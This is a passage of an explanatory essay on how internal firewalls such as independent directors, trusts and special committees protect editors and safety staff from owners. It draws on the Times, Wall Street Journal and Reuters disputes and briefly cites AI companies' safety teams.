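# What Makes Internal Firewalls Hold When a Commercial Owner Disagrees

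## What is an internal firewall, and how can an owner get past one?

An internal firewall is an arrangement meant to let one part of a company decide certain matters against the wishes of its owner or top executives. Some newspapers have one to stop the proprietor from interfering in news coverage. Companies on a stock exchange have an audit committee, a group of directors who act as intermediaries between the executives and the accountants checking the executives' figures. Large British banks must run their high-street business as a separate company with its own board. "Owner" here means whoever can normally direct the company. This can be a proprietor, a parent company, a controlling shareholder (one with enough votes to elect the ordinary directors alone) or, where thousands of people hold the shares, the executives and the large investors together.

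Suppose a woman owns a newspaper and a chain of care homes. The paper's editor has documents showing that one of the homes faked its inspection records, and the owner wants the story dropped. Without a firewall, she can tell the editor to drop it and replace the editor if they refuse. A similar conflict arises when an auditor finds the faked records and the owner wants the finding left out of the accounts, or when an AI company's testers discover, a week before launch, that the new model gives usable instructions for making a poison. Protected staff are the people whose judgement a firewall shields, here the editor, the auditor and the testers. The oversight body is the committee, board or trust that enforces the firewall from inside the company.

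The question arises at AI companies because their safety teams, which test models for danger or research how to make them safe, work for the same executives who want to release the models. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Chan (2026) of the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

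### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the top executives, and the executives hire everyone else. Many large American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of the business. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. Even a majority shareholder has to go through the directors. When one tried to appoint officers directly, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, refused to recognise the appointments, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) recounts.

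She can, however, replace the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The Delaware Code has two exceptions relevant to firewalls. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove them unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect a particular director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, and Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* cites a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Chancery also struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Editors and safety researchers have none of these protections. They are employees, and executives can normally dismiss them unless a contract, the charter or a statute prevents it.

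Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can remove a director by ordinary resolution, a simple majority of the votes cast, "notwithstanding anything in any agreement" between the company and the director. Lawyers have found a way to soften this rule by giving a director's own shares extra votes. A British legal note on Mondaq explains that a director whose shares carry, say, three votes each may be able to defeat the resolution.

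A subsidiary is a company whose shares belong to another company, its parent. It has its own board, and according to the government's notes on the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others. The notes allow exceptions where the company's constitution or an agreement with the company permits them. RPC's *Oscars 2026* (2026) gives the example of a constitution that lets a nominee director follow the instructions of whoever appointed them. Two subsidiaries whose boards look identical can therefore differ greatly in how far the parent may instruct the directors, although in both the parent usually elects them.

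Directors of Delaware corporations owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even if it turns out badly, when most of the directors had no conflict of interest, took due care and acted in good faith. British directors must act in the way they believe in good faith will promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, while considering employees, the community and the environment. The official notes on this part of the *Companies Act 2006* add that a company may have a purpose other than its members' benefit, and its directors must then pursue that purpose.

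None of this obliges a director to print the care-home story. A newspaper director who sincerely believes the story will frighten off advertisers, and votes to hold it back, has probably broken no duty in either country. Other investors in the paper might complain that the owner sacrificed it to her care homes, but if she holds every share, there is no other shareholder to complain. Company law mostly protects investors, so a firewall meant to protect readers or the public needs more than the ordinary rules.

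The usual addition is an "independent" director, but the word means less than it suggests. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual*, a director is independent if the board itself determines that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some ties disqualify a person automatically, such as having worked for the company in the past three years, or having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it (apart from directors' fees) in any twelve months of that period. But the exchange's stated concern is independence from management, so even a very large shareholding does not disqualify a director by itself. A company in which one holder has more than half the votes does not need an independent majority on its board or independent committees for nominations and executive pay, although its audit committee must still meet the independence rules.

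Since 2025 Delaware has relied on these exchange tests in lawsuits over conflicts of interest. If the board of a listed company finds that a director passes them, including with respect to the controlling shareholder where relevant, courts presume that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Nomination by the interested party does not count as evidence on its own. A director can pass the tests without ever having refused the owner anything. In a letter quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected that the tests generally rest on questionnaires that directors fill in about themselves, which can miss undisclosed conflicts. The state's Supreme Court upheld the new rules in February 2026, as Sidley's *Delaware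 Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports.

### Where the promise is written

There are four places where the newspaper's owner might put a promise not to interfere, and how free she is to go back on it depends on which one she chose.

The weakest kind of firewall is a company policy or a board resolution, because the people who adopted it can generally repeal it at their next meeting. Many oversight committees have no other basis. A Delaware board committee has whatever powers the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, and it cannot change the bylaws.

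The charter, the company's founding document, is stronger. It is called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles in Britain. Delaware allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people. It also allows a charter to let a special class of shares elect certain directors, so an outside trust holding that class can choose them without the main shareholders' agreement. A charter's strength depends on its amendment route, the procedure and the votes required to change it. British shareholders can change the articles by special resolution, which takes 75 per cent of the votes. The *Companies Act 2006* lets a company entrench chosen articles behind a higher hurdle, but entrenchment never prevents a change that all the members agree on. So if the care-home owner holds every share in the newspaper, she can delete any promise in its articles, even an entrenched one,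 and the promise can bind her only if someone else holds a share.

A contract survives a shareholder vote, but usually only the parties can enforce it, and they can agree to end it at any time. Someone removed in breach of a contract also tends to get money rather than the job back. A director whom British shareholders vote out may still collect compensation, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Outline answers to problem questions* notes, but loses the seat. Courts are similarly reluctant to make a newspaper take back an editor. A rich owner can therefore remove someone by paying compensation.

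An owner cannot amend a firewall imposed by statute or by a regulator's order, and a court, regulator, attorney general or minister can make her comply with it. Its strength then depends largely on whether that enforcer notices a breach and is willing to act on it.

### The powers a firewall can consist of

Looking at what the oversight body and the protected staff can do is a more useful way to understand a firewall than looking at the values, such as integrity or editorial freedom, that charters and press releases use to describe it.

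An oversight body may have a say in choosing the editor and its own members. A body that picks its own successors is much more independent of the owner than one whose members she appoints. An oversight body may also be able to block a dismissal. More broadly, it may hold consent rights, which bar the owner from taking certain steps until it agrees. These steps could include selling the paper, cutting its budget, changing the charter or, at a technology company, releasing a product. Consent rights put the burden on the owner to seek approval, whereas a right to be consulted only obliges her to listen.

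Access to information is easier to overlook. Delaware directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Under the state's guide, they should read those reports critically, but directors with no other source can assess only what they receive. It is harder to withhold information from a body that can question staff directly, or that staff can contact without going through their managers.

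An oversight body is also in a weaker position if it has to ask the chief executive for money to investigate the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange lets the committee that sets executive pay hire its own lawyers and consultants, and the company must provide the funding that the committee thinks appropriate.

The last power is the right to speak publicly. An editor can print an account of the dispute, and a committee member can publish a dissent. This needs less legal structure than the other powers on the list, but it only works if the owner cares what readers, staff, investors or regulators think.

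### How an owner gets round them

Suppose the newspaper has a decent firewall that bars the owner from dismissing the editor without the consent of four independent directors, but the owner still wants the care-home story gone.

Her simplest course is a forced resignation. She can offer the editor two years' salary to leave, or make the job so unpleasant that the editor leaves without it. Either way, the four directors have no dismissal to vote on. If the settlement includes a confidentiality clause, the editor also gives up the right to speak about the departure.

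She can also wait for the directors' terms to end and nominate a friend who passes the independence tests for each open seat. After three or four years the directors' consent is a formality, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

An owner who would rather not wait can weaken the directors by giving them no staff or lawyer, limiting them to two meetings a year, and keeping them from learning about a story until it fails to appear. In Delaware, the board normally also sets the directors' pay.

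An owner can get past a firewall by moving work away from the people it protects without removing them. For example, an owner who may not dismiss the editor can move investigations into a new unit that reports to the commercial director, leaving the editor with the title and minor work such as the crossword. A firewall that protects a post without specifying its duties does not prevent this.

An owner may change the rules, if she has a way to amend them, or ask an outside enforcer for a waiver, which is permission to depart from the rules in a particular case. Her chances are best when the newspaper is losing money, because a minister or regulator choosing between an independent newspaper that closes and a less independent one that survives will often find the second easier to defend.

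Finally, the owner can sell. A buyer of the whole company takes on its charter and contracts, but may have enough shares to amend the charter and enough cash to buy out the contracts. A buyer who takes only the title and the staff may not be bound by the old company's promises. Oversight committees are especially weak against a sale. In Delaware companies formed since July 1996, a board committee cannot approve or recommend to shareholders any step that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors, and a merger usually requires such a vote. A veto over a sale needs something more than a committee, such as a class of shares with its own vote.

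### Why only disputes test a firewall

Years without interference, which companies like to point to, have at least three possible explanations. The firewall may be deterring the owner, who knows she would lose. The owner and the protected staff may have had nothing to disagree about, because no story touched the care homes. Or the staff may already be giving way by dropping awkward stories before anyone asks them to. The record shows no interference in all three cases, but the firewall has an effect only in the first.

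The same problem arises in government. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that Congress would rarely need to hold hearings about regulatory agencies if it had them well under control. The article was answering the common view that American regulatory agencies were largely free of Congress, whose supporters cited the rarity of hearings as evidence. An agency that knows a congressional committee can cut its budget and shape its appointments will anticipate what the committee wants. The more effective these powers are as a "club behind the door", the less often anyone sees them used.

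Their test case was the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency. From 1964 to 1976, the mix of cases it brought moved with the political leanings of the senators on its oversight subcommittee. Only two of the six senators on the subcommittee in 1977 had served there the year before, and by 1979 the group's average score on a rating of how liberal legislators were had fallen from 57 to 26. The commission already had many proceedings under way and could not change course as quickly. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, after which Congress halted some of the commission's most controversial work. On this account, the commission had seemed independent for a decade because it and the senators overseeing it agreed.

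The evidence does not fully show whether the agency obeyed or agreed, particularly because the commission's chairman from 1977 had previously been chief of staff of the Senate committee that oversaw it. The distinction hardly matters for judging firewalls, because a firewall isn't tested when staff either obey or already agree.

Newsroom staff can come to give way to an owner without being ordered to. Warren Breed, a sociologist at Tulane University, wrote in 1955 that in practice the publisher sets a paper's news policy and staff usually follow it, although controlling them is harder than the publisher's formal rights suggest. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 63 per cent of UK journalists thought they had a good level of autonomy in choosing stories and 67 per cent in choosing the angle, and they did not see commercial influence as strong. They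 may well be right about their ordinary working week. But most of them will never have held a story that could cost their owner a great deal of money, and the survey doesn't show what would happen if they did.

The useful evidence comes from cases where the owner wanted one thing, the protected staff or the oversight body insisted on another, and there is a record of who won. Even in these cases, an owner may let the editor win because a reputation for independence sells newspapers or calms a regulator, and giving way when little is at stake is weak evidence of what she will do when more is. Published disputes also probably overstate how often firewalls fail, because resignations and lawsuits make news, while an owner who calls the editor, is told no and drops the matter usually leaves no public record.

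## Why did the guarantees at The Times and The Wall Street Journal not protect their editors?

Three editors with formal protection against dismissal resigned because companies that Rupert Murdoch controlled wanted them gone: Harold Evans at The Times of London in 1982, Marcus Brauchli at The Wall Street Journal in 2008 and James Harding at The Times in 2012. At each paper, the owner needed an oversight body's consent to remove the editor, but all three editors left without a vote by that body.

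### What Murdoch promised in 1981

In October 1980 the Thomson group, which had lost a lot of money on The Times and The Sunday Times after years of strikes, announced that it would close both papers the following March unless it found a buyer. It chose Murdoch, whose British company, News International, already owned The Sun and the News of the World. The combined group would be so large that the sale needed the consent of the trade secretary, John Biffen. He would normally have had to wait for a report from the competition authority, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, but the law let him consent without one if a paper was failing and the case was urgent.

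The minister skipped the investigation, and largely justified this by citing Murdoch's promises. The Leveson Inquiry's *Media Policy*, part of the report of a judge-led public inquiry into the British press, draws on the minutes of the Cabinet committee that discussed the sale. Ministers believed that those demanding an investigation mainly wanted Murdoch's assurances to carry more authority, and that writing them into the consent would deal with the problem.

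Murdoch had given the assurances on 21 January 1981 to a committee of the papers' directors and editors, Evans among them, and Times Newspapers (1981) published the main ones the next day. The assurances built on an existing group of independent national directors, outsiders who sat on the board of the papers' holding company. The company would need the agreement of a majority of these directors to appoint or remove an editor or to sell either paper. The directors would also approve new members of their own group and arbitrate in unresolved disputes. The editors would take no instructions from the owner or the managers on the selection and balance of news and opinion, and journalists would take instructions only from their editor or the editor's delegates. The board would set an annual editorial budget after consulting the editors, who could hire whom they liked within it.

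Biffen attached eight conditions to his consent. Those on editorial independence went into the articles of the companies that ran the papers, and any change to them needed the trade secretary's agreement. Anyone who knowingly took part in a breach faced up to two years in prison. Evans said at the time that no editor could ask for wider guarantees, although he later told the inquiry that he had still preferred his own bid for The Sunday Times. Jonathan Aitken, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that Murdoch had scattered such assurances around the world "like confetti" and that too many had proved worthless.

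These promises were about as strong as promises get in where the owner wrote them down, but weaker in what they let the directors do. The published list gave the directors no staff, no money for lawyers and no express power to open an inquiry or publish a finding, and it did not mention resignations. The minister who was supposed to enforce the promises also had a reason not to, because he had relied on them to avoid an investigation and would look foolish if he found them broken a year later. Evans later quoted Thomas Kiernan, a biographer of Murdoch, as saying that Murdoch expected politicians not to come after him because doing so would make them look bad. That is hearsay from a hostile witness, but it describes the incentive accurately.

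### How Harold Evans left

Murdoch moved Evans from The Sunday Times to edit The Times, and the two got on well for about six months. In *Relations between politicians and the press*, a submission to the Leveson Inquiry, Evans said he repeatedly asked for the annual budget that the undertakings promised but never got one, which later allowed Murdoch to accuse him of overspending. He said Murdoch also called in the paper's journalists without telling him. One columnist, Frank Johnson, told Murdoch he would rather not discuss the paper's coverage without the editor there. By Johnson's account, Murdoch answered that the editor's absence was the reason for the conversation.

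In December 1981 the subsidiary that published the papers transferred both titles to its parent, News International, without asking the independent directors. Evans said that only two of the nine directors had attended the meeting that approved this. The transfer mattered because a parent that holds the titles can keep them whatever happens to the subsidiary and its articles of association. The story came out in February 1982, but no one was penalised. Biffen told MPs that the company had acted on legal advice and had not been trying to escape the conditions. He said it now accepted that the transfer might be invalid, had reversed it, and would ask the directors for their consent (Hansard, 1982).

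The break with Evans came a few weeks later. Neal Ascherson's review *Cross Words* quotes an account of it from a history of The Times by Oliver Woods and James Bishop, which is sympathetic to Murdoch. The deputy editor, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor, John Grant, offered their resignations. Murdoch refused them, asked Evans to resign, and appointed Douglas-Home in his place. The company asked the independent directors to approve the new editor only after Evans had gone.

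Evans held out for nearly a week, during which Murdoch could not legally dismiss or replace him without the directors' agreement. But the directors were waiting for him to act. One of them, Lord Robens, told reporters, "We cannot move until somebody presses the button." According to The Press' *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting* (1982), a New Zealand newspaper report, Evans had contacted some of the directors and hoped to see them all, and they were arranging a special meeting. He resigned before it could decide anything. NZPA-Reuter's *Editor leaves 'The Times'* mentions press reports that he had been seeking the equivalent of 1.33 million New Zealand dollars to leave.

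When MPs asked Biffen about Evans's departure on 29 March, one called it a constructive dismissal, meaning that his employer had in effect fired him by making the job impossible. Biffen replied that an editor who thought so "was under no obligation to resign" and could have taken his case to the independent directors. Aitken objected that there had been no proper way to call on the directors. "The mechanism was there," Biffen answered, according to Hansard, and Evans had chosen not to use it. Biffen therefore found no breach of the conditions. David Astor, a former editor of The Observer, was sympathetic to Evans but asked in *Owners and Editors* (1982) why he had not appealed.

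Biffen's answer was correct about the wording but generous to the owner. The undertakings required consent to remove an editor, and an owner who asks for an editor's resignation and names a successor has largely removed him. But the directors had agreed only to arbitrate disputes, so someone had to bring them one. The editor had the most reason to do so, but he was also negotiating the terms of his exit, and his deputy had already accepted his job.

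Murdoch and Evans both gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry thirty years later, and *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2012) compares their accounts. Murdoch testified that he remembered only one conversation with Evans about the paper's policy, in which Evans shut the door and offered to print whatever Murdoch wanted, and Murdoch replied that this was not his job. He said he got rid of Evans because he had heard that the staff were close to an insurrection. Evans called Murdoch's story about their conversation "the funniest thing I've heard in a hundred years" and described a shouting match with him, on the way to dinner, over an article on the British economy by the Nobel laureate James Tobin.

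The surviving paperwork supports Evans on some points. His submission to the Leveson Inquiry included a January 1982 note in which Murdoch told him he lacked convictions, and his reply defending the paper's policies. This exchange is hard to reconcile with a single conversation about policy. Murdoch claimed that circulation had not risen under Evans, but the 1981 annual report of his own company, News Corporation, recorded a rise from 276,000 to more than 300,000. Murdoch also said that Evans "got budgets all the time", but the paper's official historian, Graham Stewart, wrote of a failure to agree a proper one.

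There was also real trouble in the newsroom. Fred Emery, the home editor, confirmed that he had told Murdoch about some of the chaos but denied using the word "insurrection". Emery also said he had reminded Murdoch that an editor could not be removed without the directors' consent, and that Murdoch replied that the guarantees were "not worth the paper they were written on". Murdoch told the inquiry he could not recall this. He may well have had both a political quarrel with Evans and a genuine management problem. The consent rule applied even when an owner had good reasons, and the directors existed partly to judge whether his reasons were political or managerial.

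### The directors' one refusal

In December 2012 James Harding told his staff at The Times that he had agreed to stand down because the parent company, News Corporation, wanted a new editor. Again, nobody had consulted the directors about the removal. One of them had earlier told the Leveson Inquiry that the directors were really trustees, whose job was to ensure that editors had adequate resources and could run the papers by their own judgement, and that any proposal to dismiss an editor needed their approval.

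This time the directors did withhold their approval, when the company wanted John Witherow, who had edited The Sunday Times for 18 years, to take over The Times and his deputy, Martin Ivens, to succeed him. Press Gazette reported that they apparently did so because they suspected the appointments were a step towards merging the two papers. The Daily Beast's *Rupert Murdoch Rides Roughshod Over Historic Times of London Agreement* (2013) called the refusal "a rare show of defiance".

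In response, Mike Darcey, the chief executive of News International, announced in his *Statement on appointment of The Times editor* that Witherow was going on leave from The Sunday Times and becoming acting editor of The Times "effective immediately", subject to formal approval by the directors. Ivens became acting editor of The Sunday Times. The undertakings gave the directors a veto over the appointment of an editor, but the company treated acting editors as exempt.

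The stand-off lasted about nine months. The directors confirmed both men in September 2013, after receiving new written assurances that the company would keep the titles separate, according to InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*. Murdoch's company had its chosen editors in place throughout, and it gave up only, for the time being, any plan to merge the papers. The directors' veto did have some bargaining value because Darcey, according to his statement, wanted them to review the 1981 undertakings and recommend to the company and the government how to cut the papers' costs. Only a minister could loosen the undertakings, and a public quarrel with the directors would not have helped persuade one.

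The government lifted the 1981 conditions in stages. In 2019 it replaced them with new undertakings that let the two papers share journalists and strengthened the arrangements for the independent directors. In February 2021 the company, by then News UK, asked to be released from the undertakings altogether. DCMS's *Media Update* (2022), a statement by the culture secretary, reports that the competition regulator found release would significantly help News UK's finances, and that Ofcom, the media regulator, expected a limited effect on the diversity of the press. She approved the release on 10 February 2022.

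Tobitt (2022), in *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end*, reported that seventeen directors of the holding company resigned, leaving only the chief executive and the chief financial officer on the board. In place of the six independent directors, News UK proposed a committee of at least three members to monitor the papers' independence and mediate disputes about it. The power to mediate is much weaker than a veto over who edits the paper, and with the undertakings gone, no minister backs the committee. The 1981 promises lasted 41 years and ended because the person who could waive them agreed to, on the ground that the newspaper market had changed.

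### The Wall Street Journal's committee

When Murdoch's News Corporation bid for Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007, Evans and others were publicly saying that the arrangement at The Times had failed, as International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* noted during the negotiations. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Conflicts at Dow Jones*, the Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for a century, first asked for a separate 12-member board for the company, on which only the five directors from outside News Corporation could hire and fire the top editors. The family also wanted guaranteed jobs for four named people, including Brauchli. It gave up these demands and accepted a five-member special committee with a right of approval.

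News Corp.'s *Agreement* with Dow Jones and the Journal's committee created that committee and corrected many of the weaknesses in the London scheme. The committee is not part of either company's board and has "perpetual existence". Its members must be independent of the companies and of the Murdoch and Bancroft families. Their terms are staggered and, after the first round, last five years. Members choose their own successors. News Corp. has ten business days to object to a choice and cannot do so unreasonably. Only the other members can remove a member. Members were initially paid $100,000 a year, and the company cannot unreasonably block a change in their pay.

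The committee must approve the appointment and removal of the Journal's managing editor, its editorial page editor and, unless that person reports to the managing editor, the head of Dow Jones Newswires. "Removal" includes changes to an editor's job that could amount to constructive termination, such as a cut in pay or a material change in duties. The committee must also approve changes to the editors' authority, which covers all news decisions and the hiring and firing of subordinates. The company has the final word on budgets. An editor in dispute with the company can appeal to the committee, whose decision is binding.

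The Dow Jones Special Committee can see the books and question the staff of News Corporation as well as Dow Jones. It can hire lawyers and investigators at the company's expense and ask a New York court to enforce its decisions. It can also publish its findings on the Journal's editorial pages, and if the editorial page editor refuses, the paper must print them somewhere else prominent. In *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007), the members told readers that some protective arrangements elsewhere lacked this right to publish, and that they did not see themselves as "a barrier to change".

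Four months later, on 21 April 2008, Murdoch telephoned each member of the committee to say that Brauchli, who had edited the paper for 11 months, was resigning. The committee published a chronology it had pieced together. Brauchli had reported no problems at its regular meeting in February. He told the members that, about two weeks before Murdoch's calls, News Corporation had informed him that it wanted a change of managing editor. He agreed to go and, according to a Reuters report relayed in Newswatch's *WSJ editor's resignation process flawed* (2008), became a consultant to News Corporation.

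The committee concluded that being told of Brauchli's resignation only afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". It also conceded that the agreement set out no process for a resignation and that there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli", as Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) quoted it. Brauchli saw no breach, saying that he had resigned voluntarily and had not thought he had to report it.

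In Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed* (2008), Dean Starkman argued that the committee had given up too easily and could have acted months earlier. In December 2007 News Corporation had installed Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times, as the Journal's publisher and Brauchli's boss. Starkman thought Thomson had transformed the publisher's role and so materially changed Brauchli's, a change that needed the committee's approval. The company would have answered that, under the contract, the managing editor expressly reports to the publisher. But Starkman's other argument is hard to rebut. Brauchli told his staff that the new owners should have "an editor of their own choosing", but the owners could not choose an editor without the committee's consent. Starkman wrote that the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers rather than to Brauchli.

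A lawsuit would still have been difficult. The contract confers rights only on the committee and the two companies, so Brauchli could not have sued under it. The committee could recover its actual losses, but it is hard to see what money it had lost. It could also ask a court to enforce the agreement, but a court was unlikely to reinstate an editor who had agreed to leave.

The committee's one remaining useful power was to refuse the successor. News Corporation proposed Thomson, who had helped ease Brauchli out. In May the committee called the handling of the departure "unacceptable", but it was satisfied that editorial integrity had not been the issue and approved Thomson as an "excellent choice". Les Hinton, the chief executive of Dow Jones, apologised, according to the marketing news service WARC. In Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008), Starkman identified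 a further problem, which was that the contract relied on an editor to bring complaints about the owner, and the new editor was the owner's protégé.

The committee got amendments in return for its approval, and Talking Biz News' *News Corp. agrees to amendments for WSJ special committee* quotes its report on them. News Corporation must now notify the committee in good time, and get its approval, before taking any action that might lead to the removal of the people who do the managing editor's or editorial page editor's work. Because the rule covers whoever does the work, the company cannot avoid it by changing the title. If the rule had existed in early April 2008, the company would have had to go to the committee before it went to Brauchli.

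No recorded dispute has tested the new wording. In 2012 the Dow Jones Special Committee had time to talk to senior journalists and interview the next editor, Gerard Baker, before endorsing him unanimously. According to InPublishing, it also unanimously approved Emma Tucker, the present editor. The company seems to have followed the procedure, but each time it proposed someone the committee liked.

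The committee's most independent public act was to criticise the Journal's coverage of the phone-hacking scandal at Murdoch's News of the World. When the scandal closed that paper in July 2011, the committee had made no public statement in more than three years (Poynter, 2011). Later that month it found no wrongdoing at the Journal but criticised the paper for being slow to pursue the story and for letting Murdoch put his side in an interview without tougher questions, according to *Special committee defends Wall Street Journal* (2011). The criticism came after the paper's coverage had already improved, and a right of consent over editors cannot prevent this sort of newsroom caution.

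The Dow Jones Special Committee still exists. In March 2026 it announced that Melanie Kirkpatrick, who had worked at the Journal for 29 years, had taken the seat of Thomas Bray, its chair for its first 18 years, and that its approval remained necessary for both top editors. Its contract would also survive the merger with Fox, Murdoch's television company, that News Corporation was contemplating in August (Roush, 2026, *WSJ parent contemplating merger with Fox*), because the agreement binds anyone who acquires the Journal.

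The Journal's committee has outlived the London directors mainly because its contract is harder to change. News Corporation needs the agreement of four of the five members to amend it, and no minister can release the company from it. The committee may also have survived partly because the owner is indifferent to it. The London undertakings kept two newsrooms apart and cost the company money every week, whereas the Journal's committee initially cost half a million dollars a year in fees and has never rejected an editor.

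### Can a rule protect an editor who agrees to go?

Biffen believed that a protected editor who resigns has waived the protection. This view has some force, because nobody can make an editor stay and an editor may have decent reasons to leave. Brauchli told the committee that his departure had nothing to do with integrity, and by his account the company had kept politics and business out of the Journal's coverage. If so, News Corporation replaced a manager, as owners do, and readers lost little.

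But the consent right also gave the editor more than job security, because it let someone outside the company ask why the owner wanted the editor out before the editor was removed. If the editor resigns in return for a payment, the owner and the editor can settle that question privately, as both may prefer, and readers have no part in the negotiation.

Without forcing any editor to stay, a tighter rule could have treated a resignation requested by the owner as a removal, and required the owner to go to the oversight body before raising the subject with the editor. The Journal's committee obtained a similar rule a few weeks too late. The London directors might have questioned Evans and Murdoch on their own initiative in 1982 if the undertakings had told them to, but Robens evidently believed that they did not. Even then, the directors might not have backed Evans. His deputy and managing editor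 were both ready to leave over his editorship, so a fair-minded majority could have let Murdoch remove him.

The oversight bodies had some success. Once the 1981 transfer of the titles became public, the company undid it and went to the directors. In 2013 the directors obtained a new written promise that the papers would stay separate, and the Journal's committee obtained an apology and a better contract. These gains concerned the institution or future disputes, and none helped an editor who had already left.

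The oversight bodies could have made more use of their power over the choice of the next editor. An owner gains much less by paying an editor to leave if the oversight body then refuses to approve a replacement until it has heard why the last editor left. Douglas-Home and Thomson were both already working for Murdoch when he picked them, and both got the job. The London directors did refuse the company's choice in 2013, but he still ran The Times for nine months as acting editor. A right to approve editors therefore has to cover anyone who does the job, for however long, including someone who steps in the day after a resignation.

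## Which newspaper arrangements have withstood an owner?

The agreements at The Times and The Wall Street Journal gave outsiders a say over the editor but left Murdoch with the shareholder votes. A few news organisations have given shares or votes to people the owner does not choose. An owner who can persuade one editor to leave will find it harder to persuade a trust to give up its share, or several hundred journalists to give up their votes.

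### One share at Reuters

In 1941 the news agency Reuters adopted a set of principles, including that no single interest, group or faction should come to dominate it. In 1984 the newspaper groups that owned the agency decided to sell shares to the public, which could have let anyone with enough money buy control. They therefore gave a single "founders share" to a new company whose directors, the trustees, had to use it to uphold the principles. Reuters' constitution barred any shareholder from holding more than 15 per cent. Anyone who exceeded the limit would lose the votes on their whole holding until the board had sold the excess, and the trustees could veto changes to the rule.

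The present version works through voting, according to a pamphlet by Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2017). If someone the trustees have not approved acquires 15 per cent or more of the voting shares, the founders share gains as many votes as it needs to cancel that person's votes, or to pass or defeat any shareholder resolution. If an unapproved buyer with 40 per cent of the votes proposed a new board, for example, the trustees could defeat the resolution with their one share. The buyer could still collect dividends but could not direct the company. The committee that nominates trustees includes judges from the European Court of Human Rights and only two representatives of Reuters' parent company.

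Murdoch exceeded the original 15 per cent limit around the time of the 1984 flotation, when he was a director of Reuters. According to The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interview with the trustees' then chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, the trustees told Murdoch to sell the excess himself or they would sell it for him, perhaps at a worse price, and he sold. Ellemann-Jensen heard the story from his predecessor, and it makes the trustees look good. But the result is easy to believe, because nobody had to judge Murdoch's intentions or wait for an editor to complain before applying the rule.

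The harder case came in 2007, when the Canadian information group Thomson offered to buy Reuters for about 705 pence a share, 43 per cent above the market price. The Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 per cent of the combined business, which the principle against domination ruled out. In Thomson Reuters' *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader* (2007), the two companies promised not to announce a deal without the trustees' support, calling this a "non-waivable pre-condition". The Mail & Guardian reported that unions representing Reuters staff in Britain, Canada and the United States wrote to the trustees to express "deep concern" about a single controlling shareholder. The trustees agreed to the deal and exempted Woodbridge from the limit.

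Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by citing another of the principles, which required Reuters to spend enough to keep its leading position. Reuters could no longer afford to do so. He recalled that at one trustees' meeting the French Impressionist paintings had gone from the boardroom floor, and by the next the company had sold the building. If the trustees had refused, he said, Reuters would have continued "down the drain". A young journalist in Beijing asked him how staff could be sure that trustees who had broken the rule once would not break it again, and he thought it was a very good question.

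In return, the trustees got the principles extended to the whole of Thomson Reuters, and Woodbridge must use its votes to support them. Woodbridge needs the trustees' consent to sell its majority to a buyer who has not accepted the principles, and if its stake falls to 35 per cent or below, the old powers return. Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won't hurt journalism* (2007) quotes the chairman at the time, Pehr Gyllenhammar, as satisfied that these commitments would protect the principles.

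But the founders share is now nearly useless against Reuters's current owner, Woodbridge, because the trustees have approved it irrevocably for as long as the Thomson family controls it. If Woodbridge votes against the principles, the trustees have to rely on a contract. The company must also consult the trustees before it appoints or removes an editor-in-chief, but it doesn't need their consent, so they have less power over the position than the Journal's committee has. Ellemann-Jensen said he would recommend using the founders share to stop a sale of the news business, but the voting powers in the pamphlet depend on who is buying shares in the parent, so a sale of one division might not trigger them.

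In the Murdoch case the structure itself protected the agency's independence. In the Thomson case it gave the trustees a real veto, which they gave up in return for promises because the agency was short of money. Those promises may have held because Woodbridge wants to keep them. The family said at the time that the principles described how it already did business, and clients have little use for a news agency they think is biased. There is no public record of the trustees making Woodbridge do something it did not want to do.

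### Journalists with a vote

Journalists at Le Monde, the French daily, held a controlling stake in it from its foundation in 1944 until 2010, when its debts forced them to sell. The buyers were Pierre Bergé, a fashion businessman, Xavier Niel, a telecoms billionaire, and Matthieu Pigasse, a banker. The pôle d'indépendance (independence body), which represents journalists, other staff and readers, kept about a quarter of the parent company. The owners nominate the paper's director, its top editor, but the nominee needs 60 per cent in a ballot of the journalists.

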